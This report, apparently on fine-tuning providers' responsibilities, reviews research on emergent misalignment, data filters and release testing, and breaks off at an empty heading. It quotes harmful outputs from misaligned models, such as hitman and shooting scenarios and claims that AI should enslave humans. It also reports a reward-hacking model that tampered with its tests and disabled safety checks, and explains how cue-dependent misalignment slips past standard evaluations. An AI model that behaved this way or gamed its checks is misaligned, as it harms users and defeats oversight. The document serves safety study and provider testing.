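# Responsibilities of commercial fine-tuning providers for broadly misaligned customer models

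## Hosted fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to make a general model better at one job, such as summarising text in a fixed format or writing code in a particular programming language. A hosted fine-tuning service runs that training for a fee on its own machines, using data or training code that the customer supplies. The provider is the company that runs the service, the base model is the model the customer starts from, and the tuned model is the result.

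Hosted fine-tuning has been a business for a few years. OpenAI opened its service to self-serve customers in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first released in February 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was an unfamiliar kind of fault for providers. A customer who caused it by accident would have a model that did its job well but behaved badly elsewhere, and might not find out until somebody got hurt.

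### A fine-tuning job from start to finish

Suppose a firm that sells bookkeeping software to small businesses wants a coding assistant that writes like its own programmers, using the firm's function names and database layout. The obvious training data is fifteen years of the firm's own code. Some of that code carelessly pastes user input directly into database queries, which lets an attacker enter a command where a name should go, and some leaves files open to every account on the machine. The firm doesn't want a harmful model, but nobody has reread the code. The code is good-faith data, meaning that someone assembled it for a legitimate purpose, even though it contains errors.

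The firm first chooses a base model from the provider's list. The list in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes several OpenAI models and others from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. With the OpenAI models, a customer can also start from a model it tuned earlier, and the effects of the earlier job carry over to the new one.

The bookkeeping firm then uploads its training file. Each example pairs a request with the reply that the model should learn to give. Here, the request is for a function that looks up a client, and the reply is the function as somebody at the firm wrote it years ago. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, gives a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands, and warns that a customer who trains on a large amount of internal data without pruning it first may get a worse model than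 expected. The warning is about the quality of the model's work, not safety, but it applies to customers like this firm. The provider now has every example, but only the firm knows that the code is old and that nobody reviewed it.

The provider may screen the file before training starts, a step this report calls the data check. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a data check for GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models that looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the file exceeds thresholds that the customer cannot change, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft charges nothing. A badly written database query fits none of these categories, so the firm's file would very likely pass.

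During training the customer controls a few settings, mainly the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples processed at a time, and the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. The provider controls the rest of the procedure and could alter it. Microsoft, for instance, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, because it is cheaper and faster than changing the whole model. While the job runs, the customer can watch the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the examples, and the share of word fragments it predicts correctly. Both measure how well the model imitates the customer's code, not how it would answer questions about other subjects.

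At the end of each epoch, the service saves a checkpoint, which is a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three. Checkpoints are meant to let a customer go back to an earlier copy if the final one has memorised the examples instead of learning from them. A customer could also go back for safety reasons, if it knew that the final model was unsafe.

The provider may then run a release check, testing the tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests each model in 13 safety categories, sets a pass mark for each, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if it gives harmful answers too often. Both companies tell the customer which categories the model failed. OpenAI also asks customers to run their own evaluations, since its tests cannot cover every use.

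If the model passes, the firm calls it over the internet by name, like any other model. The provider still hosts the model and could withdraw it, but may have little else to examine if something goes wrong. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, stores and manages tuned models on its Bedrock service but keeps none of the training data after the job ends, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. It also doesn't store what users type or what models reply, although it runs automated abuse detection, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Customers have good commercial reasons to want these protections. But if the bookkeeping firm's assistant began giving strange advice in its third month, AWS would have only the model, and the firm would have to supply the training examples and conversations. A customer that holds its own encryption key can even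 cut off AWS's access to the model.

### Three kinds of provider

How much of this a provider can see and change depends on what it is selling. OpenAI is the maker of a closed model, one whose parameters it does not publish. It trained the base model, it runs the customer's job, and it hosts the result, so it can compare a tuned model with the original at any point and can change any step. (It is also leaving the business: OpenAI has shut out new customers and will stop accepting training jobs from the remaining ones on 6 January 2027.)

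A cloud company that offers another firm's model for fine-tuning has only partial knowledge of that model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one model from Anthropic and several from Meta alongside Amazon's own. AWS runs the fine-tuning job, but it did not train Anthropic's model and has less idea of what went into it. Anthropic cannot monitor the tuned model there, because AWS gives model makers no access to the accounts where it runs their models. Similarly, for models that customers rent by usage through the older version of Microsoft's portal, *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* rules out sharing prompts and outputs with the model's maker, and the customer cannot download the tuned model. These limits make the maker, which knows the base model best, the company least likely to notice that a customer's version has gone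 wrong. Amazon's Nova models are an exception, because Amazon both makes and hosts them.

Services that train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give customers much more control. On Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes the training program and the service carries out four basic operations: generating text, calculating changes to the parameters, applying them, and saving the result. The customer's code sends the data in batches as training proceeds, and the customer decides what to reward and when to save. The customer can download any saved checkpoint and run it elsewhere. The investment firm Bridgewater used Tinker to train an Alibaba model to pick out financial news that matters to its investors.

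This third kind of provider could still screen batches as they arrive, or test a checkpoint before releasing it for download. But it has no single file to inspect and no obvious point at which the model is finished, and once the customer has the parameters, the provider cannot monitor or recall the model.

### The insecure-code experiment

GPT-4o, the main model in the experiment, is closed, so Betley and colleagues had to train it much as a paying customer would. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a simple piece of code and the reply is code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function in the reply also gives every account on the machine permission to read and change the copy. Evans (2025), the project's supervisor, points out in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the user seems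 to be a novice who might well use the code.

After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks it had not seen, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and what three philosophical thoughts it had about humans and AIs. In others, the user said they were bored or had had enough of their husband. The researchers sampled many answers to each question because a model's replies vary. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored every answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed answers that made no sense.

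GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, a suggestion that a bored user try the expired pills in the medicine cabinet, and advice that an unhappy spouse consider hiring a hitman. A model trained in much the same way on secure code showed nothing similar, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspected that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers in about half of cases after fine-tuning on insecure code.

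Researchers don't yet know why fine-tuning a model on insecure code affects its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Evans tentatively suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to slip a security hole into a beginner's program, so each training step that makes such code more probable also makes the model slightly more malicious in general. The model could fit the data by becoming malicious only when writing code, but no example shows the assistant behaving well on another subject, so nothing in the data discourages the broader change.

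The 20% rate is a solid result for one model on eight questions, but a poor guide to what would happen in any particular customer's fine-tuning job. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee noted that on a second set of questions, chosen in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue more broadly that such rates change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both of them very large. However, when Betley and colleagues had their models answer in the form of Python code, which is closer to the training examples, the rate rose, including in models that had seemed unaffected.

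The same referee objected that the experiment used data that was insecure throughout, whereas real customers would presumably train on data of which only a small part was accidentally unsafe. This objection is central to the bookkeeping case. Like the researchers' file, the firm's archive contains requests for code followed by flawed code, with no explanation. A person who knew the firm would put the flaws down to haste, but nothing in the examples distinguishes haste from malice. The archive also contains a good deal of sound code, and the original result does not show how much that would help.

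### A different fault from lost refusals

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that it can weaken a model's refusals, to some extent even when the data is harmless. Such a model, often called jailbroken, will explain how to write malware if asked, but it still answers ordinary questions normally.

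Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with jailbroken models, which had been trained not to refuse requests. The jailbroken models complied with harmful requests but showed no comparable broad misalignment. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. An emergently misaligned model can therefore harm users who make ordinary requests, whereas a jailbroken model is dangerous mainly when a user wants something harmful from it.

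If a provider's release check only sends harmful requests and counts refusals, it would catch a jailbroken model but could well pass one fine-tuned on insecure code. To catch the second model, the provider also has to ask ordinary questions, repeating each one enough times for an occasional bad answer to appear.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's assistant passes its checks, and the firm also lets clients use it for general help. A client asks what to do about a tax bill she cannot pay. The assistant recommends fraud, and she follows the advice and is ruined. The question of who is responsible can mean four different things, and the answers may differ.

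They may be asking who caused the harm, and several parties did. The firm supplied the careless code and chose to give its clients a coding assistant. The provider ran the training, and the base model's maker built a model in which training on code could affect advice about tax.

They may want to know who was best placed to prevent it. The firm could have reviewed its archive or kept the assistant to coding. The provider could have tested the tuned model against the base model, and it sees fine-tuning jobs from many customers, not just this firm. Which of them could have prevented it more cheaply and reliably depends on how well the available tests work, which has to be determined by experiment.

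A third meaning of responsibility is who accepted the risk by contract. A provider's terms may make the customer responsible for the tuned model's behaviour, even if the customer cannot test for emergent misalignment. For the rented models in its catalogue, Microsoft leaves both the customer's use and the maker's accountability for outputs to each model's licence. OpenAI asks customers in a technical guide to run their own evaluations, but one would have to check the contract to know whether skipping them has consequences.

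The last issue is legal liability, meaning whom a court would order to pay or a regulator could penalise. The contract between the firm and the provider will affect how they divide the costs. The client never signed that contract, and her claim against either of them would depend on the law where she lives.

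## Experiments on which customer data produces a misaligned model

The experiments so far suggest that an honest customer runs little risk of producing a broadly misaligned model if nearly all of its training data is sound. Wrong advice seems more dangerous than buggy code. The evidence is weakest for text that people wrote in good faith but got partly wrong, which is presumably what most honest customers with bad data have.

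### Harmful answers presented as help

The clearest cases of emergent misalignment come from datasets in which every answer looks helpful but would harm the user. The first such dataset contained insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

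Training GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned in all eight fields, and training it on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain the gap, because models trained on cartoonish answers tended to reply with absurd jokes, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even so, a customer can't assume that subtle errors are harmless.

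All the advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way they generated the advice, not to anything special about code. Domingues and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets, though some of those datasets came from Wang's team. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, models trained on wrong financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time on average, and models trained on insecure code almost never did.

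Customers who upload the same bad file could also get very different results depending on which base model they choose. Domingues and colleagues measured how far each tuned model had moved from its original rate of bad behaviour towards the worst possible rate, averaged over eight behaviours such as deception and dangerous advice. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 moved 57% of the way, although it also lost some ability, which may account for part of the change. Qwen3.8-27B hardly moved, perhaps because its unusual architecture limited how much LoRA could alter it.

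### The control datasets and inferred intent

A control dataset resembles the harmful one in most respects, so researchers can see which feature causes the harm. Betley and colleagues used two controls, secure code and insecure code requested for teaching, and neither made the model misaligned. However, the secure code is only a loose match, since Domingues and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of its requests also appear in the insecure set.

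The teaching control is more informative because Evans and his colleagues kept the insecure code and changed the request, so the request must explain the difference in misalignment. Giving a beginner insecure code without saying so is a betrayal, but it is honest to give it to a teacher who asks for it.

Wang and colleagues found some support inside GPT-4o for Evans's idea that training on the original data makes a model more malicious in general. They identified a pattern of internal activity that is strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters and was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. If Evans's idea is right, a customer's good intentions don't protect against misalignment unless the training examples show those intentions.

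The teaching result now looks weaker than it did at first. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), whose authors include Betley and Evans, found that models trained on the educational dataset do become misaligned when a prompt contains cues from the training data, which the original paper missed. Customers normally use a tuned model on prompts that resemble its training data, so their prompts are likely to contain these cues.

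### Honest mistakes

The researchers above made their data harmful on purpose. Two groups that tested text with natural errors got different answers.

Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 vulnerable functions that programmers had written for real public projects, along with poor human answers to mathematics problems and a broader set of defective questions and answers. The vulnerable functions closely match the bookkeeping firm's archive, except that GPT-4o selected the most insecure ones and wrote requests to go with them. For comparison, they also trained models on secure functions and good answers.

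Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they were also becoming incoherent. Once the researchers excluded models that were more than slightly incoherent, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data gave only slightly worse results than sound data, and not consistently. The internal pattern associated with dubious characters was not very active. The bad answers were also milder. For example, a model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested keeping a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning, which is far less harmful than hiring a hitman.

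Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, in which training on text unlike the model's own makes its output incoherent. When they had GPT-4o lightly reword the human answers before training, both the incoherence and the misalignment decreased. This is fairly reassuring for customers whose data contains buggy code. But the incoherence began after five to ten training steps, so the models that remained coherent may have learned little from the data. The researchers do not rule out that human errors can cause true emergent misalignment.

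In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where users vote on each other's answers. One dataset used the most upvoted answers and the other used the most downvoted. Training on either dataset made models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers made them more so. If this holds up, even well-chosen human answers could be unsafe to train on.

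Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Wang and colleagues counted only answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts, while Zhang and colleagues mostly compared average scores, which can fall without any answer being clearly malicious. The base models also differed. Training the same base model on both kinds of human data and scoring the results the same way would help settle the disagreement.

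### Files that are only partly bad

Wang and colleagues also tested datasets that were only partly bad, which real customers are more likely to have. They kept each dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code replies were insecure, but 25% was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice.

By that standard, the bookkeeping firm is probably safe if most of its old code is sound, while a health company with errors in a quarter of its answers is not. But neither figure is a safe limit. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have changed models' behaviour by poisoning much smaller shares of the data. In their own experiment, the internal pattern linked to misalignment was already stronger with 5% bad data, although the model gave no misaligned answers in tests.

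Ordinary tests may also miss some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* tested models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless data, or on insecure code first and harmless data afterwards. Mixing could hide the misalignment instead of removing it, so that models behaved well under typical tests but badly when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples. The bookkeeping firm's assistant might then give a client sound tax advice in an ordinary chat, but terrible advice if the question came up during a coding task.

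The topic of the bad data can matter more than how much unrelated data the customer adds. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models trained only on bad financial, medical or sports advice with models trained on the same advice plus unrelated chat. The extra chat did not eliminate the misalignment, and its effect was much smaller than the differences between topics. Financial advice caused the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

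### Faulty graders

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores each answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that rewards bad answers can therefore produce a misaligned model, even if the customer uploads no examples of such answers.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance. The model became significantly misaligned in many of these fields, and a version without safety training was affected more. An honest customer would not write such a grader but could easily write one with a loophole. In another experiment, a model from the o3-mini family was trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests meant to check its code. By the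 end of training it cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

The cheating model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. However, it more often answered confidently when a question required tools it did not have, and more often disabled safety checks that blocked a goal. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which such cheating, known as reward hacking, led to emergent misalignment, including one case in a developer's production training, so the clean result on the standard questions may not be typical. A customer with a careless grader seems more likely to get a model that deceives people about its work than one that praises tyranny.

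### Harmless data

Fine-tuning on sound data is mostly safe. For each of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on good replies, which in 12 cases answered exactly the same requests as the harmful ones. On average, the control models behaved very slightly better than before fine-tuning. The one clear exception was Ministral 3 trained on secure code, which moved 28% of the way towards the worst possible behaviour. No other control model moved more than 9%.

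Harmless but peculiar data is riskier. Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which models became misaligned after training on scatological answers, unpopular aesthetic preferences, or individually harmless facts that together identify a particular person. One dataset of the last kind has only 90 examples pointing to Hitler, and its effect depends on a particular formatting instruction in the prompt. An honest customer might well train a model on crude humour, but most business data is presumably nothing like these datasets.

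The older and better-known finding about harmless data is that it can weaken a model's refusals. According to Wang and colleagues, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that a few examples of an assistant that always accepts instructions could do this, and so could ordinary instruction-following datasets. Lost refusals are therefore probably a more common accident among honest customers than emergent misalignment, which is a different failure. In a replication for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4o trained on insecure code still refused 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% before training, but its score on a test of deception fell from 51% to 27% (higher is better).

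### Model size and length of training

The main experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested how reliably insecure code causes the effect. The researchers trained each of 12 open-weight models, from four families, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The paper's summary gives the models' range as 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, though the results include one with 4 billion. The researchers then gave the tuned models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Across all their tests, they evaluated more than a million responses.

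One of the sentences began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship. The same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg before shooting.

Training involves some randomness, so the researchers ran nearly every comparison twice. They called a model consistently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version both times. Only two of the 12 models met that standard, and three more had a significantly worse insecure version in just one run. The table shows the gap between the secure and insecure versions' average scores for these five models. It also shows how much of the coding task each model had learned at its last safe checkpoint, the last one where the insecure version was not significantly worse.

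| Base model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run | Task learned at last safe checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

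The count of two in 12 may be too low. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap in its first run than Qwen3-235B had in either run, but the result was too noisy to include.

Larger models tended to be worse affected. Across the 12 open-weight models and GPT-4o, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers concede that the two most affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for this figure, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Both results could be right if size matters mainly above about 200 billion parameters. Using a small base model does not guarantee safety, since Ministral 3 was the worst affected model in Domingues and colleagues' tests.

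The models learned the task before they became misaligned. At the last safe checkpoint, they had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, a customer could have stopped training there and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment results from continuing to train a model that has already learned its task.

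They could not choose among checkpoints in the same way for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's service saves one only at the end of each epoch. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist. Customers could lower the learning rate themselves if they knew about the problem.

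Neither remedy is likely to work as well for bad advice. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none could reach 90% of its training progress without becoming misaligned. This is partly unsurprising because the test includes sentences about human safety, a subject close to what the bad advice taught. But Zhang and colleagues found much the same with risky financial advice. Misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell, and varying the learning rate during training did not produce a clearly better aligned model that had learned the data equally well. Overtraining therefore seems to explain misalignment from insecure code well, but not misalignment from bad advice.

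Stopping training early can also leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt asks for bad behavior. When told to be evil, to be malicious or to write insecure code, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52–53%) and about twice as often as the version trained on secure code (21–27%). Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the version trained on secure code.

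### How common accidental cases are

Laboratory experiments do not measure how often real customers produce a misaligned model. The figure of 2 in 12 is a share of base models, all trained on the same thoroughly bad file, not of customers' jobs. Researchers also choose data that is likely to produce the effect. Domingues and colleagues, for example, used the most blatant version of each dataset and required at least 4,000 examples. Customers' files are presumably better on average, but they are far more varied, and a customer may train for longer than any of these researchers did.

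The rates also don't measure how often a customer's users would get a bad answer. In the *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* replication, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 20% in the original study. Its scores fell most on the questions about what it wished for and what it would do as ruler of the world. They fell by only two or three points out of 100 on the questions from the bored user and the unhappy spouse, which are more like what the bookkeeping firm's clients would ask.

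To estimate the share of customers whose models become misaligned, a provider could compare a random sample of the tuned models it hosts with their base models. Without such an estimate, any percentage is a guess. The comparison would need to use both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the customer's data, since some misalignment appears only with the latter.

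## Experiments on checking data and finished models

Neither data filters nor tests of the finished model would reliably stop a broadly misaligned model today. Content filters look for harmful subjects, so they let through most of the data that causes emergent misalignment. Testing the model before release works better, and a few dozen ordinary questions will usually expose a badly misaligned model. However, detecting a mildly misaligned model takes hundreds of answers, and a model that misbehaves only on certain subjects can pass any test that omits them.

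### What a content filter scores

The usual data check is a content classifier, a model that scores text for several kinds of harmful content and flags it if a score passes a cut-off. OpenAI offers one free to developers and reports its accuracy in 13 categories in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

The accuracy figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the cut-off for flagging a text raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the curve summarizes this trade-off over all possible cut-offs, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

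| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Stated intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Advice on violent illicit acts | 0.725 |
| Hate with threats | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
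| Harassment with threats | 0.637 |

Even a perfect score in every row would not help the bookkeeping firm, because none of the categories covers mistakes. A classifier can recognise a violent passage from its wording, but a polite reply that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine reads just like a correct one, so the classifier would need information about the right dose to detect the error.

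For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's classifier on the training data for eight harmful models, one of them trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The classifier flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The two with the most flags contained examples from HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary requests and replies. When run on HelpSteer alone, the classifier flagged 10.75% of it, including an example that reflected on why people fear death. A provider that rejected files for a few flags would therefore turn away some harmless customers while accepting most of the harmful models' datasets.

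### Predicting misalignment from the data

A more ambitious data check would have an AI model read the dataset and predict what training on it will do. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with 17 base models and 32 datasets. Some of the datasets had one narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user's bad ideas or medical answers with invented statistics. The rest were either sound or ordinary chat with flawed examples mixed in. The forecasting model estimated the chance that training on a given dataset would make a given base model noticeably worse in one of 16 ways, such as deception or seeking power.

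Leading AI models were poor at this. Shown 100 examples from each dataset, they scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every risky case above every safe one. The paper's method scored 0.80. It used an AI agent to search the dataset for corrupting patterns and write a short report, and a second step to rate how coherent and deliberate the corruption looked. A simple formula then combined that rating with how often each kind of failure occurs in general and how the base model behaved before training. When half the test cases were real failures, the method was right 69.7% of the time.

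The test was harder than real life in one way, because Chen and colleagues kept only flawed examples that a GPT-5 safety monitor would not flag, so the data was selected to look harmless. It may have been easier in another, because each flawed dataset pushed consistently in one direction. An honest customer's errors are more likely to be scattered, and the method treats scattered errors as noise. That is fine if scattered errors do little harm, as Wang and colleagues' results on human-written code suggest, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether this is true.

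The forecast also helped to find the examples responsible. An AI classifier given the forecast removed bad examples from a mixed dataset more accurately than one without it, and caught some that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter missed. However, when Chen and colleagues cleaned real chat data this way and trained GPT-4.1 on what was left, the improvement in simulated conversations was too small to distinguish from chance. A forecast of this quality could justify a warning or closer testing of the finished model, but it would hardly justify a rejection.

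### Asking questions and judging the answers

Most tests for emergent misalignment follow Betley and colleagues' method, in which an AI judge scores a model's answers to open-ended questions. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence.

Small scoring choices can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeatedly scored one set of answers from a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged the answers and whether scores exactly on the cut-offs counted. For a model trained on a legal dataset, the rate was 27% if a score of exactly 30 did not count as misaligned and 42% if it did, presumably because judges tend to give round numbers. Averaging over all the scores the judge might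 have given, weighted by their probability, gave 33% under either rule, but the choice of judge still mattered. A provider can therefore compare a tuned model with its base model using the same judge and rules, but a fixed pass mark taken from another study means little.

The judge can also misclassify odd answers as malicious. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, trained a small open-weight model on ordinary datasets, including finance questions, customer support and fiction. The usual judge found misalignment in several of the tuned models. But the researchers read the answers and found that the fiction model often drifted into storytelling, and that a model trained to write database queries sometimes answered personal questions with a query. After they told the judge what each model was trained on and what to disregard, the rates fell, leaving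 only traces of misalignment in the finance and fiction models. Betley replied that he had adjusted the original judge's instructions for GPT-4o, with a special label for stray code because models trained on code tend to produce it. A provider with customers in many fields would need to adapt its judge to each kind of job.

Hao and Andrews exclude some answers that would still matter to a provider. Their customer-support model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket. They attribute this to the model's ignorance rather than a change of character, which seems right as a point about emergent misalignment, but following the advice would be equally dangerous whatever the cause.

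### How many answers a release check needs

A misaligned model answers most questions normally, so a short test can miss it. If each answer independently has a chance r of being bad, the chance that n answers are all fine is (1 − r)^n. For a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, 0.99^300 is about 0.05, so 300 answers give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/r answers.

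| Share of bad answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 50 answers | Chance of seeing one in 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% | 33% |

Researchers' tests are often about as long as the one in the last column. In *An Emergent Mirage*, for example, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked eight questions 50 times each. That is ample to detect the original insecure-code model, which gave bad answers 20% of the time, but a model that gives one bad answer in a thousand would pass two times out of three. If a customer's users asked that model 10,000 questions a day, it would give about ten bad answers a day.

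The formula also assumes that the judge is always right. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of misalignment caused by examples in the prompt instead of by training, compared Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts with human ones on 320 answers. The judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that people considered misaligned and 1.1% of the others. At that false-positive rate, a harmless model would get about three flags in 300 answers and have a 96% chance of at least one, so a provider that blocked every model with a flagged answer would block nearly all its customers' models.

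The provider could instead count flags and compare the total with what it expects from a harmless model. But a model that misbehaves 1% of the time would collect only about six flags in 300 answers, which is too close to the three expected from a harmless one to be convincing. Telling the two models apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take more than 2,000 answers. If a person read the flagged answers, about 350 answers would be enough, even allowing for the bad answers that the judge misses, and the person would have to read only a handful of them. Wang and colleagues did something similar, reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers before they called any model misaligned.

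The 1.1% figure may be too high for ordinary models, since the judge in Betley and colleagues' experiment flagged none of the original GPT-4o's answers. A provider could find its own rate by running the test on base models it already trusts.

### Choosing the questions

Collecting more answers doesn't help if the test has the wrong questions. In the formula, r is the rate of bad answers to the test's questions, and it can be zero for a model that does harm in other situations.

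In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions or to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The gap was larger for a model trained on chat with 20% insecure code mixed in. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary conversation, but 22.3% of the time when told to put its answer in a code template.

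A provider is better able than an outside tester to find such cases, because it has the customer's training file and can write questions that resemble it. For the bookkeeping firm, the provider would ask about an unpaid tax bill in the middle of a coding task as well as in ordinary chat. It wouldn't need to know in advance which part of the file was bad.

Broad questions also miss some kinds of harm. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions with their own measures of eight behaviours. The two agreed fairly well on how badly a model had changed overall. But models trained on wrong mathematics answers scored zero on the eight questions and yet had moved, on average, 31% of the way towards the worst possible score for deception. Models trained on insecure code also scored zero, but had moved 18% of the way towards the worst score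 for discrimination. A test for deception needs its own questions, ideally ones whose true answers the tester already knows.

Standard lists of harmful requests are no substitute. When Rao and colleagues ran one on their misaligned models, it gave no strong signal.

### How much safety scores vary between runs

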